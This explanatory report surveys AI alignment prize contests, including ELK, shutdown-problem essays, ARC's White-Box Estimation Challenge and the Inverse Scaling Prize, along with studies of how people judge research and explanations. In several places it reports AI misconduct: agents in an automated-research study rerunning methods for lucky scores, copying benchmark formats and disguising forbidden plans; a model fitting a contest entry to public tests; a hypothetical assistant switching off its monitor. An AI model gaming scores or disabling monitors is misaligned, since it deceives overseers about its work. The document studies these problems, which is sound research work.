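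This was a better win condition than asking judges which entry they liked, because ARC had to describe a specific case in which an entry failed in order to reject it, and other people could check the reasoning. One entrant proposed training many reporters, giving them strange inputs and looking for the odd ones out, on the theory that direct translators would be rare and behave differently. The reply was that exponentially many variations on the human simulator also behave differently on strange inputs, and each is more likely than the direct translator, so nearly all the odd ones out would be simulators. The entrant agreed that the idea was a dead end.

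Passing the Alignment Research Center (ARC) test meant much less than failing it, because a winning entry had survived only the objections on a list, and ARC expected to find new ones. ARC also admitted that the rules weren't fully precise, kept the final decision for itself, and told entrants that it would hold ideas based only on better training data to a higher standard.

By mid-January the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received 30 proposals from 25 people. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards to eight of them, including $20,000 to Sam Marks. ARC would have paid Holden Karnofsky another $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board. ARC reports that by the end it had received 197 proposals and given 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won $50,000, and the problem remained open. ARC had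 said from the start that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to begin contributing. The contest probably did well on that measure, because it taught the known failures to many people who had a reason to study them closely.

### AI Alignment Awards and the choice of judges

The organisers of AI Alignment Awards, which Open Philanthropy funded, also hoped to find newcomers. They asked for essays of up to 500 words on goal misgeneralization or on the shutdown problem, which is how to build an AI that lets people turn it off. If there were many entries, students and junior researchers would pass the best to senior judges. An early version of the rules gave half the marks for explaining how a proposal addressed the problem and a quarter each for understanding the problem and explaining the proposal's limitations, so an entrant could do well on all three without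 a method that worked.

The panel drew complaints as soon as the organisers announced it. One machine learning researcher found, from a quick look at publication records, that the four senior judges had one first-author paper between them at a top conference in the field. He thought they were probably good judges, but that outsiders would conclude that the alignment community had plenty of money and couldn't find one senior researcher who took its ideas seriously. Sam Bowman, who was helping to run another contest, agreed that large sums, subjective criteria and a small circle of judges would together look suspicious to established researchers.

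AI Alignment Awards replied that its judges were among the few people who had thought hard about these problems. Lauro Langosco was first author of the first paper on goal misgeneralization, and Nate Soares was first author of a founding paper on corrigibility. The organisers agreed that precise criteria and a more diverse panel would be better, all else equal, but they didn't think the problems were defined well enough for precise criteria. The critic was unconvinced and guessed that more than 60% of the people in his own lab would react as he had described.

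A researcher who had written several papers on corrigibility raised a more serious problem. He associated two of the judges with the view that alignment requires a scientific revolution, and wondered how they would treat a modest proposal that wasn't based on it. He considered the technical side of corrigibility mostly solved, and listed papers with mathematical proofs. One was his rival account of a problem on which, he said, Soares's paper had "famously failed". He volunteered to join the panel. It might well have chosen different winners with him on it, and the organisers had no neutral way to decide whether he or Soares was the better expert.

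The seven main prizes totalled $61,000, well below what the organisers had been ready to pay for exceptional work. The judges were frank about the entries' weaknesses. John Wentworth wrote that one $11,000 winning proposal "isn't particularly promising, as the author recognizes", but he praised the author's grasp of the problem. He said the main idea of a $5,000 winner was new to him, and a reader then pointed to two existing papers by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham on something similar.

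The judges could assess mathematical entries with more confidence. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that an agent meant to be indifferent to shutdown can't satisfy two sensible conditions at once. The first is that if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher average value. The second is that if one action is better than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers the better action, regardless of how that action affects the chance of shutdown. Four actions are enough to produce a contradiction.

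| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

A and B have the same chance of shutdown, so the agent must prefer A, which has the higher average value. For the same reason, it must prefer C to D. But B is better than C whether or not shutdown happens, and D is likewise better than A. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, which is a circular set of preferences. Anyone can check this in a few minutes. Soares valued the result because anyone who proposes a solution must now say which condition they give up. It is a matter of opinion whether the result was worth exactly as much as the proposal that Wentworth found unpromising.

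Elliott Thornley's $16,000 entry also contained theorems, which suggest that the more useful an agent is, the more often it will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown. He proposed avoiding this by training agents to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown. Soares called the work "a great start" and wished it were shorter.

### Judging arguments and judging tests

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) launched its AI Worldviews Contest in March 2023 to find arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. According to the *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* page, the judges were to reward essays that uncovered or clarified considerations that changed their beliefs.

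*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 submissions and six winners, who shared $225,000. One of the two $50,000 winners used evidence from financial markets to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Another winner estimated a less than 1% chance that AI systems would by default become deceptively aligned, meaning that they would only pretend to share their designers' goals. Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk that the institute had already run.

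A judge is the best authority on whether an essay changed her mind, which makes this win condition easier to check. But she may be wrong about whether it should have, because a false explanation can also be persuasive. The judges also liked some essays for arguing clearly for conclusions they rejected. Schukraft could easily imagine "a different panel of judges reasonably selecting a different set of winners". This mattered little for a funder that wanted to hear the best objections to its own views, but it would be a serious problem if the prize were for a safety method that companies were about to use.

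The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, asked judges to assess tests instead of arguments. Its SafeBench competition took entries from March 2024 to February 2025 for new benchmarks that measure AI safety. Schmidt Sciences funded the $250,000 in prizes, three of $50,000 and five of $20,000. Judges in such a contest assess a benchmark once, and developers can then use that benchmark on any number of models without asking the judges again. If the judges miss a flaw, developers repeat the mistake every time they use the test.

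The rules required entrants to separate safety clearly from general capability. For example, if a benchmark consists of medical questions and counts correct answers as safe ones, a more knowledgeable model will score higher, and a company could report progress on safety without having worked on it. The organisers also excluded benchmarks released before the competition opened. That kept out work the prize couldn't have influenced, but a team with a nearly finished benchmark in March 2024 could meet the rule by waiting until the competition opened to release it.

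### Paying for work that would have happened anyway

Harms took the opposite approach to timing by awarding retroactive prizes through his Corrigibility Research Fund. In July and September 2026, he gave a total of $75,000 to about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams. He has no panel or scoring rule. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, he describes himself as a long-standing alignment researcher who had never made grants before.

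Harms didn't consider any of the past year's publications a huge leap in understanding corrigibility, and gave Hudson $14,000 for what he thought was perhaps the clearest advance. He also passed over some of the most important thinkers on the subject, including Soares, Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, because they were already well established. That is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but it makes the awards harder to interpret, because a researcher who got nothing can't tell whether Harms thought their work was weak or thought they didn't need the help.

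Harms said he had also set aside prize money for a critic of corrigibility. One commenter argued that public research on corrigibility is harmful because it could let a few people control a very powerful AI. Harms disagreed, but said he might pay for an argument of this kind, especially if it significantly changed his mind.

Hudson's paper dates from October 2025, before the fund existed, so the prize can't have prompted it and can only affect what Hudson and others do next. Harms hopes that such prizes will become "regular, predictable, and large" enough for researchers to aim for them, and planned to give more than $60,000 in December. At present, a researcher who sees a 10% chance of winning $14,000 has an expected gain of $1,400, which is unlikely to change many plans.

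People also argued about whether to reward work that would have been done anyway during the AI Alignment Prize, after the organisers rewarded a 67-page paper that its author was already writing when the contest was running. One reader saw no point in this if the aim was to produce work that would not otherwise exist. A funder replied that he wanted good alignment research to be reliably paid. He argued that refusing to pay for such work would save him some money, but researchers would then have to pretend that they had needed the prize, and nobody could check. Another participant added that the prize would gain prestige only if people trusted the judges to choose the most useful work.

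The reply is convincing for a prize that sponsors repeat every year, since researchers can plan around it, but much weaker for a single contest with a fixed budget. AI Alignment Awards gave $6,000 to a team that had built 154 sets of test questions for language models and found, among other things, that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. The team is unlikely to have done all this for a chance at $6,000. One of its four members, Ethan Perez, had also advised the contest, so the organisers divided the money among the other three.

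### What contests can show without a comparison group

Four of these contests have published enough figures to compare.

| Contest | Entries | Awards | Total paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | about 100 | 17 | $60,000 | $600 |
| ELK, 2022 | 197 | 56 | $274,000 | $1,400 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–2023 | 118 | 12 | $66,000 | $560 |
| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | 135 | 6 | $225,000 | $1,700 |

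This is good evidence that organisers can attract 100 to 200 entries on difficult questions for less than $300,000, and that a small group can read that many. It is also some evidence that prizes of $50,000 or $100,000 are not enough to produce a solution to ELK or the shutdown problem. The table can't show that larger prizes attract more or better entries, because the contests covered different questions and ran in different years, while the alignment community was growing quickly.

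To find out what effect the prize money had, an organiser needs to know what similar people did without it. After the ELK contest, ARC could have compared the weakest entrants who won $5,000 with the strongest who received a $1,000 honourable mention, and counted how many in each group were still working on alignment two years later. The two groups would have been close in ability, so a large gap would suggest that the prize, or the recognition that came with it, had kept people in the field. Choosing winners at random among entries close to the $5,000 cutoff would be an even better test. With about 20 people in each group, though, only a very large effect would be distinguishable from chance.

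Organisers could check the judging more cheaply by giving a sample of entries to a second panel that doesn't know the first panel's decisions. If Open Philanthropy had done this with its 135 essays, it could have measured how often the two panels agreed instead of relying on Schukraft's guess about what a different panel would have decided.

### How often experts agree about research

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) give numbers of this kind for research proposals. They wanted to test whether AI models can judge safety research, but first had to find out how well people do. They had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety project proposals, based on the questions behind 93 proposals by researchers. They then recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing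 it in pairs.

When the researchers worked alone, two of them agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion didn't help overall. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's revised scores with those of the two who had discussed the proposal separately, and found 49% agreement. Agreement rose to 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. A prize jury can't rely only on its confident judgments, because it must also decide about the entries it feels unsure of.

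A simple model relates these figures to a jury's accuracy. In it, one proposal in each pair is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability *q*. Two researchers then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Agreement of 53% implies that *q* is about 62%, and agreement of 68% implies 80%. A majority of five such judges would pick the better proposal about 72% of the time in the first case and 94% in the second.

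A panel can be fairly reliable even when its members often disagree, provided that their mistakes are independent. But if all five judges share a mistaken view of what alignment requires, they will agree on the wrong answer. So the complaint about the narrow panel at AI Alignment Awards deserved a better answer than a list of the judges' qualifications.

The recordings of the discussions suggest which disagreements organisers could reduce. More time and clearer writing would help in the 17% of cases where one researcher had misread the proposal, the 6% where both found the text confusing, and the 9% where one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading won't settle the 23% where the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, or the 21% where they gave different weight to qualities such as importance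 and novelty.

Judges of a real prize might do better than these researchers. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for the first scoring, and a reader of the forum post on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Prize judges also usually see finished work, which can include results as well as plans. Because one model wrote all the proposals, they may also have been closer in quality than the entries to an open contest.

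Baig and colleagues tested AI models on only 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher's choice 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the choice 60% of the time, and the others did about as well as guessing. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% in about 95% of tests, so the best result is only just distinguishable from luck.

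Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, partly because Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs from different questions. General ability doesn't seem to be enough, because Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Delaney suggests that a sponsor wait and let more advanced AI help evaluate the entries, but this depends on an ability that the models in this test had barely begun to show.

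## The record of alignment contests decided by a score or a proof

Anyone who repeats the measurement in a scored contest gets the same ranking, so nobody has to decide whose judgement to trust. ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge, the contest on small random networks, is the largest recent example in alignment. ARC runs it with the contest platform AIcrowd, and the prize pool has grown to more than $150,000.

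### Estimating an average without running the network

The networks consist of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds up the results. It outputs the sum if positive and zero otherwise. The organisers choose all the weights at random. The inputs are random numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, entrants must estimate the average output of every neuron, but only the last layer counts towards the ranking.

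Suppose a single neuron has two Gaussian inputs and weights of 3 and 4. Its weighted sum is also Gaussian, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and a standard formula gives the neuron's average output as 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. Someone who didn't know the formula could estimate the average by running the neuron on random inputs. The outputs have a standard deviation of about 2.92. Averaging *N* independent outputs divides the variance by *N*, so it divides the typical error by only √*N*.

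| Runs | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.029 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0029 |

Each extra digit of accuracy costs a hundred times as many runs, while the formula gives the exact answer after a few multiplications.

The formula stops being exact after the first layer. That layer's outputs are never negative, so they don't follow a bell curve, and they are correlated because the neurons share inputs. An entrant who works from the weights has to carry an approximate description of the outputs, such as their averages, correlations and skewness, from one layer to the next. The errors build up with depth but are smaller in wide networks, where each sum has many small terms and its distribution is closer to a bell curve. Hilton (2026) reported in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that ARC's method beats sampling on wide networks "without running the model even once".

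In a reply to the forum post *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, a contestant measured where that advantage ends. The table gives the squared error of a weight-reading method divided by that of sampling with the same amount of computation, so a number below 1 means reading the weights was more accurate.

| Layers | 256 neurons per layer | 1,024 neurons per layer |
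|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

### Three rounds and a change of shape

The June warm-up used networks with 8 layers of 256 neurons. Phase 1 opened on 18 June with 32 layers of the same width and $50,000 in prizes, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). First place was worth $25,000 and the best algorithmic contribution $10,000. Phase 2 doubled every prize.

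An entry's score is its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it used, with a minimum multiplier of one tenth. Plain sampling is a convenient baseline because using half as many runs doubles its squared error, so its score is about the same at any share of the budget above one tenth. The Phase 1 scores below are in billionths, and lower is better.

| Approach | Score |
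|---|---|
| Leading public entry, method unpublished | 18 |
| Evenly spread inputs, corrected with formulas | 91 |
| Plain sampling | 647 |
| Formulas that track the outputs from layer to layer | 997 |

The first three figures come from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's review of what others had published, and the last comes from another contestant's *Phase 1 write-up*. The entry with evenly spread inputs ran each network on 66,048 carefully chosen directions instead of random ones. A contestant proved that, for an idealised network, no fixed set of that many inputs with nonnegative weights could reduce the error by more than about 0.023%. The leader did about five times better than the published methods, and nobody outside the team knew how.

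ARC had expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling, but in Phase 1 the best ones tended to be variations on it. The leaderboard correctly showed which entries estimated the averages most efficiently, but it was a poor measure of progress in reading weights. In response, the organisers switched to networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons "to make cumulant-propagation-style methods more competitive", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution, including its spread and skewness. By the contestant's measurements, the change turned a rough tie between the two approaches into an eightfold advantage for reading weights.

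The contest seems to have worked. On 10 September, the leading public entries had mean squared errors of 17 to 20 billionths and used about 15% of the budget. One team reached 21 billionths with a method that tracked third and fourth cumulants, but it used more computation. These results are provisional because only a later run on new networks counts for the prizes. Submissions closed on 17 October, and a contestant's post said the winners would be announced on 15 November.

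The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is less interested in methods that depend heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code optimised by AI when it chooses the best algorithmic contribution, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*.

### Cheating the scorer

ARC had warned from the start that entrants could hack the counter that tracks how much computation they use. During Phase 1, two entries reached public scores of about 0.1 and 1.5 billionths, far better than any published technique could explain. Both disappeared when the organisers recomputed the leaderboard in August. jamesrahenry notes that the organisers gave no technical reason, so outsiders can't tell whether the entrants cheated or benefited from a bug.

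Another contestant found that the counter tallied the multiplications but not the additions in certain large matrix operations, which roughly doubled the budget. The contestant used the bug, then reported it and disowned the resulting score. Someone else had audited the standard operations and found no such loophole, but the audit hadn't covered operations large enough to trigger the bug.

In Phase 2, AIcrowd required entrants to do all their arithmetic through the counter, and banned compiled code, parallel threads and other numerical libraries. Automated checks flag suspicious entries, and a person reviews any that remain unresolved. Contestants kept reporting errors in the counter. The organisers said in a forum thread, *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, that they would release a corrected version and rescore the affected entries before teams chose their final submissions.

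An entrant can also tune a method to the test networks. Each Phase 1 entry ran on 50 public networks and 50 private ones. One contestant spotted an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but different amounts on the public ones, which suggests that it treated the public ones specially. The organisers replied that they would award prizes based only on newly generated networks. This is a very good defence, because they can generate as many random networks as they like from the same distribution. A sponsor testing whether a model deceives people, however, has to write each new test and then show that it measures the same thing as the old ones.

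### How far AI help took contestants

ARC encouraged entrants to use AI, partly to see how much progress it could make on a problem with a clear score. jamesrahenry, a security engineer who came 133rd of 311 in Phase 1, says that nearly every late write-up described AI agents running most of the experiments while a person directed and checked them. One entrant, who wrote an 82-page report, had not edited a line of code in the usual way during the competition. For the *Phase 1 write-up* on tracking outputs between layers, Claude proposed experiments, wrote the code and drafted the documents.

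Contestants also described what went wrong. One learned only from a second AI model's audit that GPT-5.5 had fitted an entry to the public test cases. The contestant who wrote the 82-page report warned that models working in a loop get stuck on small improvements, and wondered whether so many teams had arrived at similar methods because they had asked similar models. Another contestant ran about 90 experiments on a system whose learned component used 61% of the computation, although deleting that component made almost no difference to the results.

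These accounts show that non-specialists can now do serious work on the subject with AI help, but not how much of the progress came from the AI, because hardly anyone competed without it. The contest also reveals little about what agents could have done without people to choose directions and catch mistakes.

### From random networks to rare failures

ARC cares about average outputs because they can represent the probability of a catastrophe. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) imagine a detector that outputs 1 when a model does something catastrophic and 0 otherwise, so its average output is that probability. One process would search for the kinds of input that make the probability high, while another would train the model to make it low.

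If the invented coding assistant switches off its monitor once in 10 million jobs, the test of 10,000 jobs will almost certainly miss the problem. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, hopes to estimate the chance of such a failure from what the model has learned, before anyone has seen it happen. Developers could then train the model to reduce that estimate.

The contest is still far from estimating the probability of rare failures. The Phase 1 leader had a mean squared error of about 36 billionths before the adjustment for computation, so its estimates were typically off by about 0.0002. That is excellent for the contest, but an error of that size in a probability would be about 2,000 times the assistant's failure rate. An estimator for rare failures needs an error that is small compared with the failure rate itself, and the contest doesn't test for this.

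Random networks also haven't learned anything. Hilton compares them to the base case of a proof by induction, the first step on which the rest builds. He expects the next step, following a network through training, to be much more difficult. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest trained model ARC's researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, or adjustable numbers, and that they had failed to fully understand one with 432. The random networks in Phase 2 have 16.8 million. Full understanding is a more demanding goal than a good estimate, but a method that wins Phase 2 could still fail on a trained network a tiny fraction of the size.

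### The Inverse Scaling Prize

An earlier contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, shows that a real result can quickly lose its meaning. In June 2022 a group that included Ethan Perez and Sam Bowman offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Language models usually improve with size, so an exception might reveal a flaw in how developers train them that would worsen as models got larger.

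Entrants submitted sets of test questions, and the organisers ran them on several families of models, including private ones. They looked for a strong downward trend that appeared in more than one family. A panel also considered whether each task was important, surprising, reproducible and broad enough to support its claim, so the contest combined a score with judgement. The pool allowed for one prize of $100,000, five of $20,000 and ten of $5,000. The organisers gave eleven prizes of $5,000, and no entry met the standard for a larger one.

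In one winning task, called hindsight neglect, models had to answer whether someone had been right to take a bet. For example, a woman takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, and she wins. Her decision was bad even though she got lucky. The questions began with worked examples in which good bets had won and bad bets had lost, and larger models were more likely to pick up that pattern and answer based on the outcome.

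Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tested the eleven tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computation. Performance still declined steadily with size on only four tasks, while on six it fell at first and then rose. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reversed the trend on the hindsight neglect task.

The prize had still paid for real findings. The larger models of 2022 did worse on those tasks, and others could easily check this by running the tests. But within months it was clear that the results were not a general law about larger models. A sponsor could guard against this problem by holding back part of the money until people had repeated the tests on the next generation of models. It would have to decide in advance whether a reversed trend should count against an entrant who had described the existing models correctly.

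### Automated researchers and prizes with a clear metric

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do alignment research when they had a score to improve. The work came out of a research fellowship at Anthropic. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models:

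- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards
- following instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a proxy for the user's goal
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods and saw one another's results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate system scored the results without showing the agents the test questions.

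Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 36% on another, the geometric mean is √(0.64 × 0.36), or 48%. If it closes 90% on the first and nothing on the second, the score is zero, so an agent couldn't win by improving on one test and ignoring the others.

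The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up when another AI model tried to provoke bad behaviour in open-ended conversations. But when agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result did not generalise, which matters for anyone designing a scored prize.

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers for ideas. Each researcher had at least a year in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours and submitted 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents had an advantage, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored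 methods. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while also passing a check that the model had kept its general abilities.

Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates how good the winning method is. If 150 equally good methods have a true score of 20 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the best will score about 25 by luck. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, the agent exploited this effect by rerunning the same method in the hope of a better score. One agent called it "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these became the reported method for any failure, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

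The check on general abilities was also fairly easy to pass. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. All ten still passed because the test was too small to distinguish drops of that size from chance. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

In a test closer to a developer's real problem, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken from before most of its alignment training. The resulting model reached 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests the approach isn't limited to small models, although the audit is only a proxy for how a model behaves in use.

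Cost may matter more to a sponsor than how the agents compare with people. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the graphics processors. A $50,000 prize for the best score on the same benchmarks would cost about 50 times as much. The sponsor could run the agents itself and spend the prize money on what the agents lacked, such as a benchmark for a failure nobody has measured, or evidence that a high-scoring method fails in realistic use. Judges would have to assess either one, and the models tested in *TASTE* were much less impressive at judging research than these agents were at improving a score.

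### Prizes for proofs

In 2023, ARC also offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two mathematical questions about matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a table of numbers. For example, if a table of correlations gives 0.9 between A and B and 0.9 between B and C, the missing correlation between A and C must lie between 0.62 and 1, because no real data could produce any other value. One of the questions was whether an algorithm could tell, within a stated time, if a large table with many gaps has any valid completion. An entrant could win by finding such an algorithm or by proving, under a standard assumption, that none exists.

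Nobody fully answered either question. ARC closed the contest that December and gave three awards of $500 for partial progress. The contest was a cheap way to learn that ARC's researchers had not overlooked an easy solution. A proof would have been much easier to judge than a proposal for ELK, but ARC has since described these problems as less central to its research.

A more recent attempt to turn ARC's main research into a formal problem went wrong. ARC believes that for any computation with random inputs, some "mechanistic" method can estimate the average output at least as well as sampling. Such a method works from the structure of the computation instead of trial runs, but nobody has defined "mechanistic" precisely. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) describe a stronger conjecture, that some method always does slightly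 better than sampling. They hoped that AI systems could search for methods that met this purely mathematical standard, and that the methods they found would be mechanistic.

The standard adds up an estimator's squared error at every budget. For sampling, the total is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. A method whose error shrinks only a little faster can have a finite total. ARC's researchers found such methods for several problems, but after about six months an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a formal version of the conjecture. The researchers checked the counterexample in Lean, a proof-checking program, and now think the main conjecture is very likely false. They still believe that mechanistic methods can at least match sampling.

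The conjecture would have been an imperfect target even if it had been true, because methods that run a computation on evenly spread inputs often meet the standard without being mechanistic. ARC had the same problem with the Phase 1 leaderboard, where entries using such methods did better than those that read the weights.

Hilton and colleagues say they spent about a person-year on the conjecture, which they now consider a strategic mistake. They think they should have foreseen that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem, and shifted more of their effort to concepts, writing and infrastructure. A sponsor of proof prizes could likewise pay for a precise definition of "mechanistic", or for an example that shows why a proposed definition is wrong.

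## Experiments on how people judge explanations of AI behaviour

A sponsor can score entries only if it can measure what it wants. If an entrant submits an explanation of why a model behaves well, someone has to decide whether to believe it. Since the 2010s, researchers have tested how well people judge such explanations, first with small programs that classified reviews or defendants, and more recently with the written reasoning of large language models.

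### Plausible, faithful and useful explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that researchers often confuse plausible explanations, which convince people, with faithful ones, which accurately describe the model. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. Ratings of how good an explanation looks therefore measure only plausibility.

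Suppose a court buys a program to predict which defendants will flee if released. The program uses only addresses and marks everyone from the north of the city as risky, but the vendor tells the court that the program marks people who have missed a court date before. The court compares this explanation with its last 1,000 cases.

| | Had missed a court date | Had never missed one |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the north | 290 | 10 |
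| Lives in the south | 10 | 690 |

The vendor's explanation is false, even though it matches the program's decision in 980 cases, or 98%. A judge who checked 20 cases at random would have about a two-in-three chance of finding no mismatch (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). She would find one immediately if she looked up a northerner who had never missed a date, but to know to do that she would have to suspect that the program used addresses. The mistake would matter if, for example, the court started texting reminders and northerners stopped missing their dates. The vendor's explanation would then imply that most of them could go free, but the program would still mark them all as risky.

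In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove that an explanation can match a model in every case and still name the wrong cause. This can happen when two features always occur together. Past cases then can't expose the error, so someone would have to run the model on a record altered to separate the two features.

Simulatability, a more practical standard, measures how much an explanation helps a person predict what the model will do on new inputs. In a forward test, people predict the model's output on ordinary new cases. In a counterfactual test, they see a case with the model's output and predict what the model will do when someone changes a detail. The vendor's explanation would do very well in a forward test but badly in a counterfactual test that changed only the address.

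Explanations can also be judged by whether the trust they produce is warranted. Jacovi (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes warranted from unwarranted trust and says that warranted trust comes from a model's reasoning or its observed behaviour. In an experiment, trust is warranted to the extent that people trust the model more when it is right than when it is wrong. A simple measure is the share of right answers people accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. Someone who accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a gap of 60 points. If explanations raise those figures to 95% and 55%, she trusts the model more, but the gap shrinks to 40 points.

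Trust can be warranted even when an explanation is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer, but users would do better with them because they would tend to believe the answers with meaningful words highlighted. Such explanations might satisfy a sponsor who wants to help users catch mistakes, but they would be useless to one who wants to know why a coding assistant leaves its monitor on.

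Researchers can test faithfulness without asking people's opinions. If an explanation names five words as decisive, they can delete those words and see whether the model's decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, since all explanations simplify, and they call for measuring how faithful each one is. Six years later, how to do this remains unsettled. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models.

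### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Early studies of simulatability had mixed results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes one in which highlighting parts of a picture didn't help people predict the answers of a program that responded to questions about images, and another in which some kinds of highlighted words did help. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, pointed out that several of these studies had people predict the same cases that the explanations described, so an explanation could give away the answer.

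To avoid this, they had 32 undergraduates, all with some training in computer science or statistics, study 16 examples of a model's decisions and then predict its output on new cases. The students next saw explanations of the same 16 examples and predicted the new cases again. A separate counterfactual test used altered inputs. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The models were often wrong on the chosen cases, so students couldn't succeed by working out the true answer.

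Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted the film model's output 63% of the time and the income model's output 71% of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations, with both kinds of test combined.

| What the explanation contained | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| The most influential features, with weights (LIME) | +1.0 | +11.3 |
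| A rule that usually fixes the output (Anchor) | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| A similar known example (Prototype) | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Small edits that would flip the output | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 |

The margins of error were 9 to 13 points, so only the gain of 11.3 was distinguishable from chance. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same 2,166 responses by kind of test, similar examples also helped by 9.5 points on altered inputs. Even these two results are not very secure, because they are the best of 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 will look significant by luck at the usual standard.

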